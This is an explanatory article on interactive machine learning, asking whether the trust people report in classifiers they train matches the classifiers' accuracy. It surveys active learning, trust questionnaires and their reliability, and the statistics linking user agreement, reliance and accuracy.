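# Whether trust in interactively trained machine learning systems matches their measured performance

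## Interactive machine learning and the question of trust

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model over repeated rounds, giving labels, corrections or other feedback and seeing the model's outputs between rounds. The person need not know how the model works. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes systems that non-specialists have used to train models to recognise animal behaviours on video, or to highlight the fields of a health insurance claim that an auditor should check.

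People who train a model interactively form an opinion of it. Researchers can measure that opinion with a questionnaire, and they can also record how often the person accepts the model's outputs and how often those outputs are correct. It would be convenient if the questionnaire answers matched the model's accuracy, because a questionnaire is often easier to run than a careful test of the model.

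### Training and testing a classifier

Most of the relevant experiments use a classifier, which is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories. A spam filter is a classifier with two categories. A program that reads the hand signs of a sign-language alphabet needs one category per letter. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, produces the rule that connects a hand position with a letter. It infers the rule from training data, a collection of examples that someone has already marked with the right answer, or label.

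*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) describes the procedure. The program first turns every input into a list of numbers, called features. For a hand sign, these might be readings from sensors on a glove. The algorithm then fits a function that takes the features of each training example and returns its label. The function can then label inputs that were not in the training data, which is its purpose.

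A classifier that had merely stored its training examples would label all of them correctly and might still fail on the next input. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. To guard against it, they divide the labelled examples in two, train the classifier on one part and test it on the other. If it labels 160 of 200 test examples correctly, its accuracy on that set is 80%. Where labels are scarce, researchers may use cross-validation, in which they repeat the split several times, so that each example is in the test set once, and average the results. Both methods give an estimate that assumes future inputs will look more or less like the ones already collected.

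### Training in rounds

In the traditional workflow, specialists assemble the dataset, train a model on all of it and measure the result before going back to the people who wanted the model. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe a project in which machine learning practitioners and biochemists tried to group protein structures. The practitioners brought a grouping to each meeting, the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, and the practitioners went away to compute another. They found this so slow that they wrote new algorithms that let people inspect and correct many groupings in one sitting.

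That later version is interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately after the person's input, in one particular respect, and only slightly. Their standard example is Crayons, a program that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented in 2003. The user brushes over parts of a photograph to mark them as foreground (a hand, say) or background. Crayons trains a classifier on the marked pixels and shows how it divides the whole picture. If the edges of the hand come out wrong, the user brushes there and looks again. Most users reported concentrating on the parts Crayons had got wrong.

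Dudley and Kristensson point out that training on all of a user's brushstrokes in a single batch would produce the same final classifier. But the user would not have known where to put the strokes without seeing the classifier's errors. The experience of correcting these errors may also affect trust, so someone who has spent half an hour correcting a classifier may rate it differently from someone who receives the identical classifier finished.

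### Who picks the examples

In active learning, the system chooses which examples the person labels. Suppose a company has 5,000 customer emails, wants to separate complaints from everything else, and has labels for 20 of them. One round, following the cycle in Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, runs like this:

1. The program trains a classifier on the 20 labelled emails, and the classifier computes for each of the other 4,980 a probability that it is a complaint.
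2. A query policy, the rule for picking and ordering examples, selects one email to show.
3. The person reads it and labels it.
4. The program adds the email to the training data, which now holds 21 examples, and retrains. The probabilities shift, and the next round begins.

The simplest common query policy is uncertainty sampling, which selects the example on which the classifier is least certain. With two categories that is the email whose probability lies nearest to 0.5. An email at 0.51 gets picked ahead of one at 0.98 or 0.03. With more categories the program can compute the entropy of the probabilities for each example *x*,

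H(x) = −Σ P(yᵢ | x) log P(yᵢ | x),

where the sum runs over the possible labels yᵢ, and pick the example for which H is largest. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly, and for two categories it leads to the same choice as the 0.5 rule.

Uncertainty sampling can save a lot of labelling. Settles drew 400 points from two neighbouring clouds and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It reached an accuracy of 0.7 with 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 with 30 chosen by uncertainty sampling. On a real task, separating newsgroup postings about baseball from postings about hockey, the accuracies after 30 labels were 0.73 and 0.81 respectively. A known weakness of the method is that it can select an example that sits on the classifier's boundary but resembles nothing else in the collection, so its label helps very little. It is still the usual choice. In *Reassessing Active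 Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Respondents reported 33 recent projects with human annotators, and uncertainty sampling dominated among them.

Uncertainty sampling complicates the study of trust because the person answering the queries sees the emails the classifier is least sure about, those with probabilities near 0.5. If the classifier's probabilities are sound, it is right on only about half of these emails, however well it does on the rest.

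People may also dislike being questioned. Amershi and colleagues describe a study by Maya Cakmak and co-workers in which participants taught a robot by example. The participants found its constant questions annoying and one-sided, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked questions only some of the time, it learned just as fast and people liked the sessions better. These ratings were of the interaction, so they do not settle anything about trust, but they are an early sign that a trainer's experience can change without a change in how fast the robot learns.

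In machine teaching, the person picks the examples instead of the learner, and picks them with the learner in mind. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare the approaches on a very small problem. The learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the threshold are labelled negative, and the rest positive.

- With *n* random labelled numbers, the gap around the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels.
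- With active learning, each query can fall in the middle of the interval that remains, and the answer rules out half of it. The error shrinks as 1/2ⁿ, and about 10 queries are enough.
- A teacher who knows the threshold can supply one negative and one positive number, less than 0.001 apart, on either side of it. Two examples do the job, and they would do it for any precision one cared to name.

The teacher's advantage depends on knowing the answer and how the learner will use the examples, and real people often fall short on both. But they may know of examples that a query policy would miss. According to *Machine Teaching* (2017), uncertainty sampling does little to discover rare clusters of positive examples. If one complaint email in a thousand is written as a poem, the classifier may give all such emails a confident but wrong score, and the policy will not select them. A person who remembers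 the poems can search for one.

Many systems mix the two arrangements. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) suggests that recording who makes each choice is more informative than putting a whole application in one category. This advice makes sense for research on trust, because whoever picks the examples also determines which of the classifier's mistakes the person sees.

### Trust, and why it matters to the person who trains

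Most researchers start from a definition that comes from the study of autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. An agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability is important because there is hardly any room for trust if the outcome doesn't matter to the user, or if the user can check every output without effort.

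Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the machine's output. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds the opposite case, in which someone has little trust in a system but has to rely on it.

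Trust can also be too high or too low for a particular machine. Lee and See use "calibration" to describe how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. Their example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust in automatic controllers, rejected them and lost much of their benefit. With a classifier, the corresponding behaviours are over-reliance (accepting wrong labels) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones).

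Unlike users of a finished system, people who train a classifier interactively affect how good it becomes, and they often go on to use it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build filters for unwanted YouTube comments, the kind of tool a person would use every day. The paper divides interactive training into three phases in which the user looks at the model's outputs, gives feedback, and then judges its overall performance and decides whether to stop. A user who trusts the model too much in the last phase stops early and relies on a poor filter, while one who trusts it too little keeps labelling needlessly or gives up on a filter that worked.

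There is some evidence that people stop training at the wrong time. Dudley and Kristensson cite a study of an image-search tool in which users typically kept training after the model had reached its best performance and ended with a somewhat worse model. It is unknown whether they continued because they distrusted the model; they may not have noticed that its performance had peaked. Professional projects depend less on the trainer's judgement. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 39% of such projects stopped when the budget ran out, 30% after a test on held-out examples, and only 3% on the basis of a human assessment. Stopping too early or too late is mainly a concern for people who train classifiers for themselves.

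Other systems have no point at which training stops. Dudley and Kristensson mention a tool for screening medical papers that keeps learning while its users work through their list. If such a tool treats accepted labels as confirmed, a user who trusts it too much will feed its mistakes back into the training data.

Designers have reasons to want users to trust these systems more. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, list building trust by involving people among the attractions of the interactive approach. Greater trust is a benefit only if the classifier is accurate enough to warrant it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, note that if giving feedback changes trust by itself, it could lead people to misuse the systems they helped to improve.

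### What people say, what they do, and how often the system is right

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the existing measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. These all describe the person, so comparing trust with performance also requires a measure of the classifier. Few studies of trained classifiers use physiological signals, which leaves three kinds of measures: what people say, what they do, and how often the system is right.

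Take an invented archivist, Ruth, who spends an afternoon training a classifier to sort scanned letters into business and private.

- **What she says.** At the end of the day she marks the statement "I trust this classifier" with a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is her rated trust.
- **What she does.** She looks through 100 new letters with the classifier's proposed labels and accepts 82 of them. Her agreement with the classifier is 82%.
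- **How often it is right.** A colleague has carefully labelled 200 other letters that played no part in the training. The classifier gets 156 of them right, an accuracy of 78%.

It is hard to tell from a single set of measurements whether Ruth's trust matches the classifier's performance, because nobody knows what accuracy a rating of 4 out of 7 should correspond to. Changes are easier to interpret. Suppose she trains the classifier for a second afternoon, after which her rating is 6, she accepts its labels for 92 of 100 fresh letters, and its accuracy on the colleague's 200 letters is still 78%. Her stated trust and her acceptance of the labels have both risen, but the classifier's accuracy has not. If the fresh letters resemble the colleague's, only about 78 of the 100 labels were right, so she must have accepted at least about 14 wrong ones.

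The question is whether a change in one of these numbers comes with a change in the others. Even the first two, stated trust and behaviour, can change separately. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted the probabilities that a model reported, partly to allow for the way people misjudge probabilities. People's decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely, but their answers to the question "Do you trust the model more?" did not change. Earlier results are mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong link between stated trust and behaviour and others that found wide gaps, including one in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Such gaps are not very surprising. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, two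 people may both follow a machine's advice when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, and a record of their choices would not show the difference.

The participants in the experiment by Nizri and colleagues used a model's predictions but did not train the model. Ruth has also put in two afternoons of work, seen a particular selection of mistakes, and watched the classifier change, or seem to change, in response to what she told it. Any of these could shift her rating without changing any label on the colleague's 200 letters.

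## What questionnaires on trust, deception and collaboration measure

Ruth's rating came from one statement, "I trust this classifier". A single answer like that depends on how she read the word "trust" and on her mood at the end of the day. Researchers therefore often use a questionnaire, also called a scale. They ask each person to rate several statements, called items, and average the ratings. The meaning of the average depends on which items the scale includes.

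### Two scales for trust in machines

The trust scale that AI researchers use most comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), which was followed by a journal version in 2000. They built the scale from vocabulary rather than a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped reduce a long word list to 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 strongest words, ten of them with automated systems in mind. The researchers used these judgements to group the words into 12 clusters and wrote one item for each cluster.

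People rate every item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items are negative. "The system is deceptive" represents a cluster of words that contains *lie*, *betray*, *phony* and *cheat*, while an item about acting in an "underhanded manner" represents *sneaky* and *steal*. The other three negative items concern suspicion, wariness and harmful outcomes. The seven positive items cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Some of these are much narrower than the clusters they represent. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a cluster that includes *honesty*, *friendship* and *love*.

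Jian and colleagues called this a proposed scale and said it still needed validation. They suggested validating it by letting a system get worse and checking that people both use the system less and rate it lower.

Madsen and Gregor designed their scale, published in 2000, for computer programs that advise people on decisions. The *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduce all 25 items, five for each of five constructs.

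| Construct | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | "The system performs reliably." |
| Perceived technical competence | "The system correctly uses the information I enter." |
| Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what the system does." |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." |
| Personal attachment | "I like using the system for decision making." |

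None of the 25 items mentions deception. Someone who suspects a program of misleading them can only express that suspicion by giving low ratings on items about something else, such as faith.

### Fitting a scale into a training session

Answering 12 or 25 questions after every round would interrupt the training, so researchers usually ask once at the end, pick out a few items, or write their own, as Iuzzolino and colleagues did for an experiment on active learning. Many also reword the items they borrow. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of established trust scales, for instance from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". The name used for a technology affects how people judge it, so researchers need to check a reworded scale again, but few do.

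McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, shortened the Jian scale more carefully. They had 540 people read descriptions of AI systems and fill in all 12 items. They kept the three items that agreed best with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to use the system. These cover being confident in the system, finding it reliable, and being able to trust it. The short form is practical for repeated use during training, but it omits every item on deception, suspicion and integrity, so it cannot measure perceived deception.

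Keeping all the items causes a different problem, because training a classifier can itself change the answers to some of them. People become more familiar with a classifier by spending an afternoon training it. If a person's answer to "I am familiar with the system" rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, the average of the seven positive items goes up by more than half a point. Madsen and Gregor's item about correctly using "the information I enter" is also affected by training. It measures the perceived competence of a decision aid, but when people have been correcting labels, it is close to measuring whether they think the classifier used their corrections.

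A questionnaire item can also create the match between trust and accuracy that a study is testing for. One trust questionnaire in the *Supplementary Materials*, written for a search-and-rescue task, asks what percentage of a teammate's responses were correct. This item measures perceived accuracy, so including it in a trust score makes the score follow accuracy more closely, whether or not trust does. A scale with separate subscales avoids this problem. The HRI Scale Database (2024), in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, describes a 16-item scale by Malle and Ullman with subscales for performance, which use words such as "predictable" and "consistent". A researcher can compare those subscales with accuracy and leave out the others, although the database lists no test of the scale's validity.

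Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original Jian scale is skewed toward positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 may therefore reflect less trust than it suggests. Comparisons between groups are safer, provided the skew is about the same in each.

### Whether perceived deception is only low trust

Perceived deception is how misleading or underhanded a person says a system seemed. It measures an impression, so a system can score high without having deceived anyone, and one that deceives people successfully should score low.

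People who mark a system "deceptive" may only be saying that they don't trust it, in which case distrust is not a separate attitude. Jian and colleagues took trust and distrust to be opposites because ratings of the two correlated at −0.95 or −0.96. However, these correlations run across words, and different people supplied the two sets of ratings. They show that a word close in meaning to "trust" is far in meaning from "distrust", but not that a person who trusts a particular machine has no distrust of it. Someone might trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust its scientific references.

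Researchers study how people's attitudes are organised using factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together. If a single attitude lies behind all 12 Jian items, people who rate a system high on "reliable" should rate it correspondingly low on "deceptive", apart from random error. If there are two, the negative items should correlate more strongly with each other than with the positive items.

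Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire measures trust and distrust as separate factors, using answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, with one system performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot got basic questions wrong, answering that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. A two-factor model, with the five negative items as distrust and the seven positive ones as trust, fitted the answers clearly better than a single factor. One index of fit rose from 0.887 to 0.952, meeting its target of at least 0.95. Another improved from 0.157 to 0.103 but still missed its target of below 0.06. Two factors also fitted better in the group's preliminary 2023 study of an AI that valued real estate, but that AI always performed well.

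Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 across all the videos, partly because the contrast between good and bad systems pushed the two scores in opposite directions. Among people who had watched the same video, the correlation is only about −0.46, based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. A viewer's trust in the chatbot therefore predicts that viewer's distrust fairly poorly.

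The split between trust and distrust may have more to do with the wording of the items than with people's attitudes. Some people skim or misread negative sentences, and others tend to give high marks to everything. Either habit can split a scale into a positive and a negative factor even when there is only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which other researchers have found in scales for usability and website design. They point to emotions as evidence for two attitudes: positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were pure opposites, each kind of feeling should correlate equally strongly with both, but with opposite signs. However, a habit of marking everything high would raise all four correlations a little and produce much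 the same pattern.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and could not rule out the wording explanation. In their first analysis, the item about being wary loaded almost equally on both factors. They still consider the 12-item total suitable for measuring trust, while Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against computing it. For anyone interested in deception, a separate score for each factor is better, because readers can still combine the two scores but could not recover them from a published total.

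Even if trust and distrust were separate factors, perceived deception would not be an attitude of its own, because the distrust factor also includes wariness and the expectation of harm. Newer results differ on whether people judge a machine's integrity separately from its competence. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), 455 people answered 14 items, and the two on integrity grouped with those on competence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a different scale and found that integrity merged with benevolence, at a correlation of 0.97, while competence remained separate. Because the items differed, the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't firmly support the assumption that people separate a machine's honesty from its skill.

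Researchers also differ on whether to place deception under trust or distrust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) keeps "The AI is deceptive" as one of 22 items in a trust scale. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), which analyzes Reddit discussions, treats distrust as a separate concept and lists deception, dishonesty, opaqueness and unreliability as separate dimensions of it. The researchers proposed these dimensions based on a literature review and their own discussions, so the list does not show that ordinary users make the same distinctions.

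### Honest but wrong, accurate but opaque

An email classifier that mislabels a third of messages but shows low confidence each time is unreliable but not misleading. If people judged trust and deception separately, they would rate such a system low on both.

The bad chatbot that Scharowski and colleagues showed people comes fairly close to this case. Its only fault was that it gave wrong answers to easy questions. Average trust was 2.00, against 4.57 for the good chatbot, and average distrust was 4.81, against 2.31. These errors alone were enough to more than double the distrust score. Some viewers may have thought that a chatbot that calls the sky brown must be lying, while others may only have been wary of it, which also counts as distrust. The average over five items does not distinguish these reactions, so a high distrust score is poor evidence that people felt deceived.

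A user has grounds to rely on a classifier that is right 95% of the time, but if it gives no reasons, the user might still feel that something is being kept back. The scale may be unhelpful here too, because the second Jian item reads "underhanded (concealed)" in the *Supplementary Materials*. A careful respondent could agree that the classifier's workings are concealed without meaning anything sinister, and would probably give "underhanded" alone a lower mark.

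In one experiment, McGrath and colleagues varied how well a system was described as performing. In another, they varied its described integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. In both, the worse system scored between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations lower on the 12-item trust questionnaire. Systems that lacked integrity also scored lower on the three-item form, even though it does not mention integrity. A low trust score can therefore mean that people think the system performs poorly or that they think it is working against them.

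Neither group varied error and concealment together and reported the deception items separately, and settling the question would require both. For now, it is reasonable to treat perceived deception as a separate concept that existing scales measure poorly. Studies of perceived deception should report the answers to "deceptive" and "underhanded" on their own and check that they don't simply rise with the number of errors people see.

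### Perceived collaboration

Perceived collaboration is how far a person reports that they and the system worked together and that their input mattered. It describes how the work went, so it differs from trust, which concerns what the system will do for the person. The two are easy to confuse because both are favourable opinions of a system. A person can trust a scanner that has never taken any input from them. They can also enjoy working with a classifier that visibly uses their corrections, and still check each of its labels because they have seen how many corrections it needed.

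Some scales mix questions about performance with questions about teamwork. A robot-trust questionnaire by Kristin Schaefer, also in the *Supplementary Materials*, asks what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully" and "have errors". It also asks whether the robot will "act as part of the team" and "be a good teammate". Making the robot friendlier could therefore raise its trust score without changing its error rate. This would be a serious flaw in interactive training, because people who give feedback have more opportunity to feel part of a team than people who only watch.

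Credit for the result is also different from collaboration. Asked how much of the finished classifier is her own work, Ruth might answer "nearly all of it", because she labelled the letters and the program merely copied her. She would be taking most of the credit while describing very little collaboration. Someone else might feel that the sessions were a joint effort and still credit the good result to whoever designed the algorithm. People can also rate collaboration halfway through, but they can't assign credit for a result until there is one.

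Perceived collaboration, like perceived deception, is an impression. People may feel that their labels mattered even when the program did not use them. Testing whether the labels did matter requires comparing the classifier's outputs with and without them.

### How much a weak scale can hide

Short, home-made scales tend to be noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree with one another. For a scale of *k* items,

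α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of people's answers to item *i* and σ² is the variance of their total scores. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who mark one item high also mark the others high, the totals spread out more and alpha approaches 1. Provided the items measure the same thing about equally well and their errors are independent, alpha estimates the scale's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people and not random error.

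When the items have equal variances, the formula reduces to

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄),

where r̄ is the average correlation between two items. With r̄ = 0.38, a scale of 12 items has an alpha of 0.88, and a scale of three such items has 0.65. This is the ordinary price of cutting a scale. The three-item form by McGrath and colleagues escaped it, with an alpha of 0.97. By the same formula its items must correlate at about 0.92 on average, so they are nearly the same question asked three times.

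A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the full Jian scale, although its alpha was 0.94.

Reliability limits the correlation that a study can observe. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and the errors are unrelated to everything else. They then add nothing to the covariance between two scores, but they do increase the variance of each. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it shrinks:

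observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

This is the attenuation formula. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed one can be at most the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For two scales with a reliability of 0.65 each, the ceiling is √(0.65 × 0.65) = 0.65. For one such scale against a measure without error, it is √0.65, or about 0.81. (In a small sample the observed figure can exceed the ceiling by luck.)

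Low scale reliability reduces moderate observed correlations by the same proportion. If trust and perceived collaboration truly correlate at 0.5 and both scales have a reliability of 0.65, the expected observed correlation is 0.33, which a small study could easily miss.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to correct an observed correlation for random error. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the alphas were 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, so dividing the observed −0.70 by √(0.94 × 0.88) gives about −0.77. Random error thus explains only a little of the gap between their result and a perfect −1, though the formula doesn't correct for systematic habits such as marking everything high.

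An unreliable trust scale weakens trust's correlations with other measures by the same factor, so it cannot explain why one correlation is much weaker than another. Suppose that, in the same group of people, rated trust correlates at 0.5 with agreement and at 0.05 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy may be low because accuracy was measured on too few test examples or because all the classifiers were about equally good. Otherwise, trust is more closely related to agreement than to accuracy.

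A comparison like this requires more than a questionnaire, but many studies use nothing else. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. Some of those also record behaviour, so the share that relies on self-report alone must be lower, though the estimate doesn't give that figure. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies in research on whether humanlike machines seem eerie, and found that most used subjective measures of trust and that most relied on still images or hypothetical scenarios.

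The validation studies have the same limitation. McGrath and colleagues explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system once they included its trust score. But participants also reported those intentions in a questionnaire, minutes later, about a system they had only read about. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but their trust in its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

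## What agreement and accuracy measure

Agreement compares a classifier's labels with those of the person using it, and accuracy compares them with an answer key, such as the 200 letters that Ruth's colleague labelled. Agreement is easier to measure because any session in which a person reviews labels produces a figure, whereas an answer key takes extra work to make. Whether agreement can substitute for accuracy depends on how often the person is right and whether the person and the classifier make the same mistakes.

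### Deriving agreement from accuracy

Suppose Ruth sorts letters into business and private before she sees the classifier's labels. She is right with probability *h*, and the classifier is right with probability *m*. With only two categories, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since two wrong labels must then be the same label. If their errors are independent, meaning that Ruth is no more likely to slip on a letter the classifier gets wrong than on any other, the first case has probability *hm* and the second (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*). So

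agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.8 and Ruth has an accuracy of 0.9, they agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the letters. A temp with an accuracy of 0.6 would agree with the same classifier on 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 of them. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the difference between Ruth's accuracy and the temp's.

Rearranging the formula gives

agreement = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)m,

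so agreement changes 2*h* − 1 times as fast as the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier improves by 10 points, its agreement with Ruth rises by 8 points and its agreement with the temp by 2. For someone who guesses, with *h* = 0.5, agreement stays at 0.5 whether the classifier is perfect or useless. For someone who is wrong more often than right, a better classifier produces less agreement.

With more than two categories, two wrong labels may differ, which lowers agreement. In a sign-language alphabet with 26 letters, if errors are spread evenly across the 25 wrong letters, the second term is divided by 25 and the temp's agreement drops from 0.56 to about 0.48.

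Ruth could also solve the formula for *m* and work out the classifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. But she would first need an answer key to measure her own accuracy, and she could use that key to test the classifier directly.

### When the mistakes coincide

Independence is a doubtful assumption in interactive training because the classifier learns from the person's labels. If Ruth files all the family solicitor's letters as private when they belong under business, the classifier will probably learn to do the same, and the two will agree on these letters even though both are wrong.

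Let *c* be the share of examples that both get wrong. To find the share that both get right, start from 1, subtract Ruth's errors and the classifier's errors, and add back the shared ones, which this subtracts twice. That gives *h* + *m* − 1 + *c*. Adding the examples that both get wrong,

agreement = h + m − 1 + 2c.

With Ruth's accuracy fixed at *h* = 0.9 and the classifier's at *m* = 0.8, agreement is 0.70 if they share no mistakes and 0.90 if the classifier repeats every mistake Ruth makes. A classifier that copied her labels perfectly would have an agreement of 1 and an accuracy of 0.9.

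People and models can share mistakes without any training, because some examples are hard for everyone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people's ratings matched the model's on 69.6% of the images the model got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong. If people's mistakes were independent of the model's, the second figure would be at most 30.4%. It was higher, so people tended to go wrong on the same images as the model.

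### The same agreement from opposite behaviour

In most systems, people see the classifier's label first and then accept or reject it. Suppose two of Ruth's coworkers, Omar and Lena, each check the same 100 labels, 80 of which are right.

| | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Share of the classifier's errors accepted | 60% | 20% |
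| Accuracy of the final labels | 80% | 96% |

With two categories, rejecting a label means choosing the other one, and the table's last row is calculated that way. Omar over-relies on 12 wrong labels and under-relies on 8 right ones, and his final labels are no more accurate than if he had accepted every label without checking. Lena over-relies on 4 wrong labels and never under-relies. Both have an agreement rate of 84%, so that rate does not distinguish them.

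*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much final accuracy can vary at a given acceptance rate. If an AI system is right on 7 of 10 recommendations and a person accepts 7 of them, the final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which 7 they accept. For Omar and Lena's classifier, an acceptance rate of 84% can produce a final accuracy anywhere from 64% to 96%. The paper proposes a quality score that is 0 at the bottom of this range and 1 at the top. Lena scores 1 and Omar scores 0.5. A person who accepted 84 labels at random would score about 0.2, so Omar has some ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

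Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" to mean an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. By that definition, Omar and Lena both over-rely by four points, and the measure does not show Omar's eight rejections of correct labels. Some papers use the term this way and others apply it to single decisions, so two papers can report opposite findings about the same behaviour.

### What the person would have decided alone

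Lena accepted 80 right labels, but she may have relied on the classifier for none of them. Perhaps she read each letter, reached her own answer and noticed that the classifier had the same one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to decide, then showing them the AI's advice, then letting them decide again. They leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice coincide, because such a case cannot reveal whom the person relied on. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

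- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and whatever is missing from 100% is under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the original answer, and whatever is missing from 100% is over-reliance.

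Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw which words had influenced it. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference just at the usual threshold of significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference well within chance. Rated trust hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to take good advice without raising the trust they reported. The questionnaire alone would have missed this apparent effect.

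Researchers have not settled on these ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Ten used the older definition, which ignores the first decision, ten used an approach like that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used technology dominance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the terms used when a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one. This is appropriate reliance under the older definition but "beneficial over-reliance" under technology dominance. One way to address this is to report several measures for the same decisions, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does with agreement, the rate of switching and both ratios.

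Asking people for an initial decision also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Interactive training often lacks the step too, because the program fills in its guess before the person looks.

### How much to rely, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that counting right and wrong acceptances ignores how good the person's grounds were. A label that is 90% likely to be right is worth accepting, yet the count records over-reliance whenever it turns out wrong. They define a person's reliance level as

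γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own),

the probability of siding with the AI when the two differ. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same example and both recommendations, and who knows how often each is right in such circumstances. A person can fall short of the ideal by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss. The other shortfall, discrimination loss, comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions.

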